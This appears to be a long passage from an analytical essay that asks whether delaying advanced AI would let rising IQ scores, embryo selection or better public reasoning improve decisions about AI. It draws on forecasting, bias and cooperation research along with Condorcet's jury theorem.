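After a ten-year delay, people aged 47 to 60 would be those born between 1976 and 1989. In the flat case above, they would average 100, compared with 98.8 for people that age today. There would be no further gain after these 1.2 points, because every later group of that age would also average 100. If the leaders of 2056 are in their seventies, they are in their forties now. The decades of experience they will gain before then could easily matter more than a point or two on a test.

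### What happens to the highest scorers

Very high scorers may be especially important if making AI safe depends on a few hard technical discoveries, and their number changes much faster than the average. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the number of people per 100,000 above each threshold is:

| Threshold | Average of 97 | Average of 100 | Average of 103 |
|---|---|---|---|
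| 130 | 1,390 | 2,275 | 3,590 |
| 145 | 69 | 135 | 256 |
| 160 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 7.2 |

A 3-point rise in average IQ nearly doubles the share of people above 145, and a 3-point fall roughly halves it. The proportional change is even larger above 160. Someone who thinks a few brilliant people will decide how AI turns out could therefore care a lot about a trend that barely affects anyone else.

The share of very high scorers may not rise with the average. If the average rises from 100 to 103 while the standard deviation shrinks from 15 to 14, the share above 145 stays the same, because 145 is still three standard deviations above the average. Such narrowing is realistic, as the Danish conscripts' scores show.

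The top of the range is also hard to measure. A representative sample of 2,000 people contains about three who score above 145, and most tests have too few difficult questions to rank them. The bell curve is an approximation and may be a poor one so far from the average.

Cohort replacement slows this effect too. In the flat case, the share of adults scoring above 145 would grow by about a fifth in ten years, from 96 to 115 per 100,000, and the extra people would all be in their twenties.

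The world is probably not short of such people either. A country with 200 million adults has about 270,000 who score above 145 if the average is 100. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. Governments could probably increase the number of able people working on AI safety much faster by paying and training them than by waiting for the average to rise.

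### How long the proposed delays would last

The shortest proposals would add only weeks or months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes speed limits on using AI to improve AI. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable new model to develop its successors.

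Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project modelled this rule in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it stayed in place throughout. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

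In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. FLI (2023) conceded in its FAQ that the safety measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped a pause would help build political support for them.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra time. But Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) could now greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from studying them. Two years of cohort replacement, by contrast, would add only about 0.3 points to the adult average, even in the flat case.

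Other proposals involve much longer delays. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for policymakers, aims to prevent it for 20 years. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a halt of "potentially decades" because five years might not be enough to solve alignment. They would consider lifting it after researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and other conditions were met. Bostrom notes that the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no time limit.

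The next table applies the cohort model to delays of these lengths, treating each as if it began in 2026:

| Delay | Change in adult average if youth scores stay flat | Change if they fall by 2 points a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 months | less than +0.1 | less than +0.1 |
| 6 months | +0.1 | less than +0.1 |
| 2 years | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 10 years | +1.25 | +0.1 |
| 20 years | +2.0 | −0.7 |
| 30 years | +2.25 | −2.25 |

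No delay in the table adds more than 2.25 points, and those long enough to add 2 points are also long enough for falling youth scores to cause significant harm.

A delay may also end earlier than planned. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as perhaps the closest precedent. The treaty had a 15-year term and let either side withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The Soviet Union collapsed long before that term ended. A plan that produces benefits only after 20 or 30 years depends on an agreement surviving changes like this.

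The effect of a delay also depends on when advanced AI would otherwise have arrived. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their biggest reason was an estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress.

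Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people remain sceptical, but that Christiano, who in 2013 argued against slower growth, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

If these forecasts are right, today's adults will face the decision unless someone arranges a delay. If the sceptics are right and advanced AI does not arrive until 2046, most of the remaining cohort gains will happen without a delay, and waiting another ten years would add only 0.25 points in the flat case. The case for waiting based on the trend is therefore strongest when AI is close, which is also when people have the least time to agree on a long delay.

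### Making people smarter on purpose

Yudkowsky and Soares want a long delay partly so that biotechnology can produce better researchers. They explain why in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment can be solved in principle, but that human researchers are not intelligent enough to tell a real solution from one that only looks right. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they had learned how to turn lead into gold.

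People who wrongly expect an idea to work usually find out when an experiment fails. Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone, so researchers would have to be right the first time. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect an idea to work only when it really would.

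*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of creating many people whose abilities are 7 standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of 205. An upward trend could not produce useful numbers of such people. On a bell curve, about one person in 780 billion would score that high. If the average rose by 3 points, about one in 190 billion would, and far fewer people than that are alive.

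### How embryo selection works

Embryo selection is the method closest to use. Doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body, take a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA. A computer then adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants to score each embryo, and the parents can choose which one to implant. Nucleus Genomics, an American company, sells tests that cover about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predict height and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*.

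The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is roughly:

gain in IQ points = i × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

Here i is how many standard deviations the best of several embryos is above their average, about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. R² is the share of IQ differences between people that the genetic score can predict. The formula halves it because siblings differ less in their genes than unrelated people do.

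| Share of IQ differences predicted | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 20% | 5.5 points | 7.3 points |

According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest, the best embryo would be about 7 points above the average of the ten, and the model would have to predict nearly a fifth of the variation in IQ. Radar Digital also reports that several organisations dispute the model's accuracy.

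Real gains would probably be smaller than these. Some embryos fail to implant, so parents may not get their first choice. Genetic scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people studied. Part of what the scores predict comes from the homes that well-educated parents provide, which would be the same whichever embryo the parents chose.

At present, selection would hardly affect a whole population. If 1% of parents used it and their children gained 5 points, the average for that birth year would rise by 0.05 points. The share scoring above 145 would grow by about 2%.

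Much larger gains would need iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman described in 2009 and developed with Bostrom in 2014. Scientists would select the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine those to make new embryos, and select again. This would fit several generations of selection into much less time than one human childhood and could, in theory, raise a trait by several standard deviations. The main obstacle is reliably producing healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

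### How long enhanced researchers would take

A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that an enhanced person born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, by which time advanced AI may have arrived. The post's author argues that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still reduce the risk over a 40-to-50-year horizon.

That reply works only if AI takes that long to arrive or if governments hold it back. Even if doctors could produce highly intelligent children by 2030, the children wouldn't start work until the early 2050s. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to need years or decades to solve alignment, so the delay would have to last until about 2060 or later. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but the method is even more speculative.

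Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancement cannot win a race against AI companies, and they say governments must shut down frontier development first. They call the success of any such plan "very uncertain" and recommend investing in several others.

### Objections to enhancement

If a simple change made people more intelligent without any harm, and intelligence helped people survive and have children, natural selection would probably have spread it already. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls this "Algernon's law". A change that raises intelligence may therefore have some disadvantage, such as worse health. But selection in a laboratory can be much stronger than natural selection, and some disadvantages that mattered in the past, such as needing more food, matter less now. Nobody knows what would happen at 7 standard deviations above average, because genetic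 scores come from studies of people in the normal range.

A person with an IQ of 200 might also be no better able to control a superintelligence than anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably reply that enhanced researchers would have to work out how to build an AI that was not hostile, rather than outwit a hostile one. They also hope that higher intelligence would cure overconfidence, a separate claim that needs evidence about how intelligence relates to judgment.

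Enhanced people could also seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares take this worry seriously, though they think humans with ordinary brains and emotions would be far easier to understand than an AI. They suggest starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and giving them well-designed institutions to work in. But slow enhancement would lengthen the delay further.

The ethical objections begin with choosing embryos. Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, regards a service that lets parents pick the most genetically acceptable embryo as sinister. Supporters can answer that twentieth-century eugenics relied on governments sterilising people against their will, whereas these parents choose freely. That answer is weaker for a team of engineered researchers, because a government would probably organise the programme and would want the children for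 its own purpose. The children could not agree to this in advance, and some might prefer a different career, such as music.

Parents may not feel entirely free either. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) argues that screening companies press parents to help their children compete from the start of life. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) points out that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Public funding would reduce that inequality within a country, but children in countries that could not pay for the service would still go without.

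Public opinion may be a smaller obstacle than these criticisms suggest. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for traits unrelated to health. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. But avoiding a low score is very different from trying to create a genius, and Americans might accept screening as a private choice while opposing a government programme.

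Yudkowsky and Soares think people can stop AI development before settling any of this. They argue that opponents and supporters of enhancement can back the same shutdown and decide later whether to ban enhancement or subsidise it.

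## Whether higher scores bring better judgment

People with higher test scores tend to read data more accurately and make somewhat better forecasts. But they seem about as likely as anyone else to favour evidence that suits their own side. A rise of a few IQ points would therefore improve some parts of judgment slightly and leave others almost unchanged. Opinion polls and records of public language also show little sign that judgment has improved in recent decades.

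### Intelligence and rational thinking

The psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes intelligence from rational thinking, which he defines as choosing sensible goals, acting in ways that serve them and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. Intelligence tests measure how well people can reason when told exactly what to work out. They do not measure whether people reason carefully without being told to, or whether they judge welcome evidence as strictly as unwelcome.

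Some errors become rarer as test scores rise. In one reflection problem, people are told that all flowers have petals and that roses have petals, and asked whether it follows that roses are flowers. Many say yes because they know that roses are flowers. The right answer is no, because the two statements allow for other things to have petals too. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, gave problems like this to university graduates and found that the graduates' results correlated at 0.34 with their scores on Raven's pattern puzzles.

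High scorers are also better at setting aside what they believe when researchers tell them to. For example, researchers might ask people to assume that everything people smoke is healthy and that people smoke cigarettes, then ask whether it follows that cigarettes are healthy. The correct answer is yes, even though cigarettes are unhealthy.

Without such a warning, the advantage often disappears. In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and Richard West list several well-known errors that are largely unrelated to intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. One is base-rate neglect, ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case. People who see two versions side by side can notice that only the base rate differs and work out that it must matter. In ordinary life people usually see only one version, so they have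 to spot the possible error for themselves.

These results come from university students, and some may not hold for other adults. Zhu and Feldman recruited 860 Americans online and repeated a set of experiments on whether people who are good with numbers are less swayed by how a figure is presented, for example as a success rate instead of a failure rate. Their results largely confirmed that they are.

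### Myside bias

Myside bias is among the biases with the weakest known links to intelligence. In the 1980s, David Perkins asked people to list arguments about public issues. More intelligent people thought of more arguments in total but hardly any more against their own position. Maggie Toplak and Stanovich later asked students to write arguments for and against proposals such as making students pay the full cost of university. The students gave more arguments for the side they already favoured, and the imbalance was no smaller among students with higher cognitive ability.

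Stanovich and West also looked at beliefs that people might hold because of their own habits or loyalties. Smokers, for example, were less likely than other students to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. People who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely than John Kerry's voters to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer. Stanovich and West found this bias on 15 issues, and it was no smaller among higher-ability students than among lower-ability students on any of them.

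In another experiment, American students read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle in a crash. About 78% said the United States should ban it. A second group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car that Germany was supposedly thinking of banning, and only 51% said Germany should ban it. The statistic was a real one about the Ford. Students who scored above the median on intelligence showed as much bias as those who scored below it.

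Some of the 27-point gap may have an innocent explanation, since an American might reasonably feel less entitled to tell Germany what to ban, or know less about German roads. But the other experiments do not have this weakness, and they also found no link with intelligence.

Students' test scores are also less spread out than those of the whole population, which makes any correlation look weaker. This is unlikely to explain the results entirely. If the true correlation were 0.3 and students' scores were 60% as spread out as the population's, researchers should still find a correlation of about 0.19 among students, but several studies found one close to zero.

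Yudkowsky and Soares hope that much more intelligent researchers would notice when they were rationalising. These experiments give little support to that hope within the normal range of ability, and they cannot show what would happen far above that range.

### Numerate people and gun-control data

A well-known experiment suggested that reasoning skill could make bias worse. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) tested two explanations for public conflict over scientific questions. One was that people lack the knowledge and skill to understand the evidence. The other was that they use whatever skill they have to protect their group's beliefs. Protecting those beliefs could even be in their interest, since one voter's opinion on guns has almost no effect on crime but may matter a great deal to friends and neighbours.

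The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, and then a small table of invented results. For some people the table was about a skin cream. In one version, 223 patients who used the cream improved and 75 got worse, while 107 who didn't use it improved and 21 got worse. That means 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others, so patients did better without the cream. But the cream looks effective because 223 is the largest number in the table.

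Other people saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns in public. One version of the table suggested that the ban reduced crime, and another that it increased crime. The more numerate people were much more likely to find the right answer about the skin cream, but on guns they mostly found it when it agreed with their politics. Highly numerate people were about 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the data favoured their side than if it did not. The gap was about 25 points among less numerate people.

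A plausible explanation is that numerate people accepted the tempting answer when they liked it and checked the percentages when they did not. If so, a population could become more divided over a contested technology as its reasoning improved, and j in the formula for the gain from waiting could be negative for such questions.

Later experiments have not supported this conclusion. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), a larger study, failed to reproduce the main finding. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration. They found that people reasoned worse about data that contradicted their politics, but did not find that highly numerate people were more polarised. They had planned for a considerably larger sample, so they could have missed a modest effect.

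The strongest test is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which used a large, nationally representative sample of Americans and five contentious issues. People were more accurate when the right answer suited their politics, even after adjustment for their prior beliefs, so this was not simply because they double-checked results that surprised them. But numerate people were more accurate whether or not the answer suited them.

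Even the basic bias does not always appear. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* describes a similar experiment with 1,114 people, using data on masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans were about equally accurate on every topic.

On balance, political bias seems to affect how people read data, though the effect varies with the issue, and the claim that numerate people are more prone to it has not held up. This is more favorable to the trend argument than the original experiment was. More numerate voters would probably read the evidence on AI more accurately, including evidence they disliked, although some bias would remain.

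### What predicts accurate forecasts

A decision about advanced AI depends on forecasts, such as how likely a system is to escape control or whether a rival country will keep to an agreement. Mellers, Philip Tetlock and others studied forecasting skill in 743 people who each made at least 30 predictions about world events in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2013. Questions included whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on a certain date and whether North Korea would test a nuclear device.

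The tournament scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between each forecast probability and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. The forecasters averaged 0.30, while giving every outcome an equal chance would have scored 0.53.

Forecasting was partly a lasting skill. The researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions, and the best group stayed clearly ahead for the rest of the two years. Several things predicted who would do well:

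| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy | Randomly assigned? |
|---|---|---|
| Revising forecasts often | 0.49 | No |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | Yes |
| Spending longer on each question | 0.30 | No |
| Pattern puzzles (fluid ability) | 0.23 | No |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | No |
| Training in probability | 0.17 | Yes |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 | No |

The link between fluid ability and forecasting accuracy is some of the best evidence that intelligence improves real-world judgment. Even among these forecasters, who were already well above average, higher scores went with better forecasts. But ability mattered less as people gained practice. Its correlation with accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50.

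Open-mindedness was a weak predictor, and its effect was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork. The way it was measured may partly explain this. Forecasters rated how far they agreed with seven statements about good thinking, and their average score was 5.9 out of 7, which left little room to tell them apart. People who say they welcome opposing evidence may also behave differently when they meet it.

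Revising forecasts had the strongest link with accuracy, partly because a later forecast can draw on newer information. The link disappeared when the researchers looked only at people's first forecasts.

The results for training and teamwork are easier to interpret, because the researchers randomly assigned people to each. The training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for wishful thinking. Teams of about 15 people shared news articles and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. If about half the forecasters were in each condition, a correlation of 0.17 means trained people were about 0.34 SDs more accurate than the rest. The advantage for people in teams was about 0.6 SDs.

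Tournament forecasters could learn from their mistakes because questions stayed open for only 109 days on average and forecasters saw their scores whenever one closed. Someone judging whether a superintelligence would be safe may have no similar cases to learn from, which would make forecasting AI harder. Good judgment about AI may therefore depend more on knowledge and careful argument, and less on practice, than success in the tournament did.

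### Belief in conspiracy theories

If the twentieth-century rise in test scores led to much better judgment, signs of improvement should appear outside the tests. No survey has directly measured the quality of public judgment over several decades, so researchers rely on indirect measures.

Polls on conspiracy theories are one of the more useful, because they ask about beliefs that usually go beyond the evidence. Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022), in *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, took 37 questions from American polls conducted between 1966 and 2020 and asked them again with the same wording. Belief rose significantly on 6 questions, fell on 15 and did not change significantly on 16. On average it fell by almost 4 percentage points. Some of the longest comparisons are:

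| Belief | First poll | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| More than one person was responsible for killing President Kennedy | 50% (1966) | 56% |
| The killing of Martin Luther King was part of a larger conspiracy | 59% (1981) | 33% |
| Reagan's campaign made a deal with Iran to delay the release of hostages | 43% (1991) | 12% |
| The government faked the moon landings | 6% (1995) | 10% |
| The government is hiding evidence of UFOs or alien visits | 49% (1996) | 50% |

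The results were similar in Europe. The researchers polled people in six countries in 2016 and 2018. Of their 35 comparisons, 27 showed no significant change, 7 showed a fall and 1 showed a rise. In eight American surveys between 2012 and 2021, the researchers also found no growth in a general tendency to see secret plots behind events.

These polls are good evidence against the popular belief that conspiracy theories are spreading fast, but weaker evidence that people have become more sensible. Pollsters tend to ask about a theory while it is in the news, and many people may later drop it because they have forgotten about it. Belief had usually fallen further when more time had passed between the two polls, which fits this explanation. People who distrust institutions may also have become less willing to answer surveys, which would hide a rise in belief.

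A poll also records a conclusion, not the reasoning behind it. Someone might reject a conspiracy theory only because their friends do. But belief in a Kennedy conspiracy is at least as common as it was in 1966, even though Americans gained well over 10 IQ points in the following decades. Higher scores alone don't remove such beliefs.

### The language of books and politicians

Researchers have also looked for signs of reasoning in the words people use. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* (Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues, 2021) tracked the 5,000 most common words in millions of English and Spanish books published between 1850 and 2019. Words associated with science and quantities, such as "method", "data" and "percent", became more common until about 1980 and then declined. Words associated with belief and feeling, such as "trust", "hope" and "soul", did the opposite. The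 balance between the two groups changed similarly in the *New York Times*.

Part of the change came from the mix of books in the collection. Fiction grew from about 5% of the English collection before 1975 to about 35% in recent years, and novels contain more words about feelings. Scheffer and colleagues found the same pattern in non-fiction, but with a smaller recent rise in words about feeling and belief.

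In *Using big data to track major shifts in human cognition*, DeDeo repeated the analysis with four newspapers. The long rise in rational language appeared in all of them, but the later fall was much less consistent. Rational language peaked in the *Guardian* in the 1950s, 30 years earlier than in the *New York Times*, and the fall was weaker in local papers from Pittsburgh and Santa Fe. None of the four newspapers had the faster decline after 2000 that would suggest social media was to blame. DeDeo also points out that a book almost nobody read counts as much in the collection as a bestseller.

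Even a real change in vocabulary might be only a change in style. DeDeo gives the example of the officials who planned the Vietnam War and used scientific and logical language to justify what they already wanted to do. Writing may also have become less formal since then, with more authors saying "I feel" where they would once have said "the results indicate". Scheffer and colleagues argued in *Reply to Sun* (2022) that their method summarises the main changes in word use without searching for any particular pattern. This makes it less likely that they chose words to fit a theory, but it cannot show why the words changed, so their study is weak evidence about how well people reason.

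Speeches in the United States Congress are closer to the decisions that matter here. Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues studied 8 million speeches from 1879 to 2022 in *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches reveals a shift from evidence* (2025). They listed 49 words that suggest an appeal to evidence, such as "fact" and "proof", and 35 that suggest intuition, such as "guess" and "believe". A computer model then scored each speech by how close its words were in meaning to each list, with higher scores for speeches closer to the evidence words.

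Evidence-based language became more common from the 1940s, peaked in 1975 and 1976, and has since fallen to its lowest level in the period. Both parties followed this trend, though Republicans' scores fell more steeply in the 2021–2022 session. Giving every topic equal weight, or allowing for changes in word meaning, produced a very similar trend.

The score does not measure whether a speech is true or its conclusion is wise. Politicians may also have changed how they speak because their audience changed. The House of Representatives began televising its proceedings in 1979 and the Senate in 1986. Party leaders also have considerable control over who speaks. A member who appeals to voters' feelings on television might still study the evidence carefully before a vote. *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* links the decline to a populist idea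 of honesty, in which seeming sincere matters more than getting the facts right.

Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* that contrarian claims about climate change became more common in Congress between 1994 and 2023.

American politicians appealed less and less to evidence during decades when the public's test scores were still rising. Higher scores among voters therefore need not produce more evidence-based politics, though this doesn't show that politicians became worse at reasoning.

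### Knowledge of politics and science

Knowledge predicted accuracy in the forecasting tournament about as well as intelligence did, and Americans' knowledge of public affairs has changed little. The Pew Research Center compared surveys from 1989 and 2007 and found that the share of adults who could name the vice president fell from 74% to 69%, while the share who knew that the country had a trade deficit rose from 52% to 68%. In the national civics test for American 13- and 14-year-olds, the average score was 150 in both 1998 and 2022, after a small rise and fall.

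Science knowledge has been fairly stable too. In surveys for the National Science Foundation since the early 1990s, American adults have answered about six in ten basic factual questions correctly. Many more of them now have degrees, so one might have expected a larger improvement.

Short quizzes like these barely test whether people can weigh evidence. They are still relevant, because someone who doesn't know how a government or an experiment works will find it hard to judge a claim about AI, however well they reason. To judge claims about a new technology, people would also need knowledge that older surveys could not have covered.

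### What 3 more points could change

A rise of 3 IQ points is 0.2 SDs, more than twice what cohort replacement could add in a ten-year delay if young people's scores stay flat. We can estimate its likely effect on forecasting from the tournament if we assume, generously, that a 3-point rise across the whole population would help as much as a 3-point difference between two people.

The correlation between intelligence and accuracy was 0.22, so the simplest estimate is that a 3-point gain, or 0.2 SDs, would improve accuracy by 0.2 × 0.22, or about 0.04 SDs. The true figure could be about twice as large, because the intelligence tests were short and imprecise and the graduates' scores were probably less spread out than the general population's. An improvement of 0.04 to 0.09 SDs would move an average forecaster from the 50th percentile to between the 52nd and 54th.

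Training in probability improved accuracy by about four to eight times as much, and teamwork improved it even more. Governments could introduce both without delaying AI or waiting for a new generation. They could also give officials AI assistants to help with forecasts.

A similar calculation works for interpreting data. Suppose that 40% of people can correctly interpret a table of safety tests like the one about the skin cream, and that success correlates at 0.3 with intelligence. A rise of 3 points would increase the share to about 43%, and the 1.25 points that a ten-year delay might add would increase it to about 41%.

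Even these small gains could matter in a close vote, and they would probably help people on both sides of an argument. But 3 more IQ points would do little to make people fairer towards evidence they dislike. If AI became as divisive as gun control, a voter's party could easily affect how they read a safety report more than 3 IQ points would.

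## Whether better reasoners make societies decide better

Small improvements in individual judgment can greatly improve a group's decisions if people make their mistakes independently, but most of the improvement disappears when they share the same mistakes. In experiments, more capable groups cooperate more and tend to perform somewhat better, but the evidence about whole countries is weak. A few executives and officials also make most of the important decisions about advanced AI, and they may respond more to competition than to how well the public reasons.

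### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about majority votes. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each of n voters, where n is odd, picks the correct option with probability p, and one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is:

P = sum, for k from (n + 1) ÷ 2 up to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

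Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. For example, if each of three voters is right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one voter.

Larger groups do much better. With 1,001 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time. At 53%, it is right about 97% of the time. But if each voter is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right about 26% of the time.

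This is the best theoretical support for the idea that a small rise in reasoning ability could matter a lot. Raising individual accuracy by 2 percentage points would raise collective accuracy by 23 points, so s would be large in the formula for the gain from waiting.

But s is large only when each voter's chance of being right is close to 50%. In the earlier example, a rise of 3 IQ points increases the share of people who can read a table of safety tests from 40% to 43%. If everyone else picks the tempting wrong answer, the majority in a group of 1,001 people is almost certain to be wrong both before and after the rise. If everyone else guesses, about half of them are right by luck, so the majority is almost certain to be right even before the rise.

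In bigger groups, the range of individual accuracy that matters is even narrower. With a million voters, raising each voter's chance of being right from 49.9% to 50.1% raises the majority's chance of being right from about 2% to about 98%. Better reasoning would therefore change the outcome only on questions where the public was almost evenly split between right and wrong.

The theorem also assumes that one option is correct. There is a right answer to whether an AI system will escape control, even if nobody knows it yet. But better reasoners may still disagree about whether to accept a small risk of disaster in return for faster medical progress, because that depends partly on what people value.

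### How shared mistakes remove the gain

A secret ballot does not make voters independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people who never talk to each other can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot, noisy room. Party loyalty could have a similar effect if myside bias leads millions of people to misread the same report.

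One simple model of shared mistakes includes an opinion leader whom other voters sometimes copy. Suppose the leader is no more accurate than anyone else, and each of the other 1,000 voters has a 10% chance of copying the leader's vote. The majority is then right this often:

| Each voter is right | All 1,001 vote independently | Each has a 10% chance of copying the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 49% of the time | 26% | 49% |
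| 51% of the time | 74% | 51% |
| 53% of the time | 97% | 56% |

If about 100 voters copy a leader, their votes are enough to decide most of these elections, because the other 900 are so evenly split. The majority is then little more accurate than the leader. Raising individual accuracy from 51% to 53% in this case adds about 5 percentage points to the majority's accuracy, compared with 23 when everyone votes independently.

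Misleading evidence limits how accurate even the largest groups can be. Suppose the public evidence points the right way 70% of the time. Each voter is right 65% of the time when the evidence is good and 35% when it is misleading, or 56% overall. A majority of 1,001 independent voters with that average would almost never be wrong. But because these voters all rely on the same evidence, the majority is right only about 70% of the time. The majority would still be right about 70% of the time if every voter became 2 percentage points more accurate in both situations.

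Better reasoners could raise this limit by noticing misleading evidence more often, looking for their own evidence, or asking for tests that nobody had run. This matters for AI because most people who judge a new system will depend on the same few safety tests, which the company that built the system may have run. Independent tests could improve the decision more than a public that interprets the original tests slightly better.

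According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion gives each person a wider range of evidence but also makes people's judgments more alike. A group gains most from discussion when its members start with different information, and a rise in average reasoning ability does not create that variety.

### Cooperation in repeated games

Many collective failures happen when people understand the problem but don't trust each other to act on it. A standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

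In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) tested whether more intelligent groups escape this trap more often. They ran experiments with 792 people, mostly students at a British university. In the main experiment, they gave students a test of pattern puzzles, then invited higher and lower scorers back to separate sessions without telling them why. In each session, students played a prisoner's dilemma with one partner for several rounds, then started again with another.

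Each player earned 48 points a round if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 50 and left the other with 12. A defector therefore gained 2 points at first but could lose 23 in every later round if cooperation broke down. After each round, the same pair had a 75% chance of playing another.

The higher and lower scorers cooperated about equally often at the start. By the end, the higher scorers cooperated 80% to 90% of the time, while the lower scorers still cooperated only about 40% of the time. The lower scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, giving up later earnings for a small immediate gain. A few of these defections were enough to undermine trust across the session.

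The gap disappeared in a version of the experiment where nobody could gain by breaking an agreement, so higher scorers were not simply better at every kind of game. It also mostly disappeared when the chance of another round fell to 50%, with both groups cooperating at similarly low rates in all but one unusual session.

Able people cooperated more when they expected to meet again and could see that cooperation would pay. These conditions may not hold in a race to build superintelligence. If each side thinks the winner will gain a permanent advantage, it has little reason to protect a relationship it expects to end soon.

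The experiment also gives limited support to the idea that a society's average reasoning ability matters. Proto and colleagues ran some sessions that mixed higher and lower scorers, and cooperation in these did not differ significantly from cooperation in the high-scoring sessions. The higher scorers punished defection more consistently and may have taught the others to cooperate. A group might therefore need enough capable people to set an example rather than a higher average.

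The difference in ability between the two groups was also much larger than any likely change during a delay. If the researchers split the students near the middle, the groups' averages differed by about 1.6 standard deviations, or 14 to 24 IQ points depending on how much the students' IQs varied. If the effect scales linearly, the 1.25 points that a ten-year delay might add would raise cooperation by 2 to 4 percentage points, and only in situations like this game.

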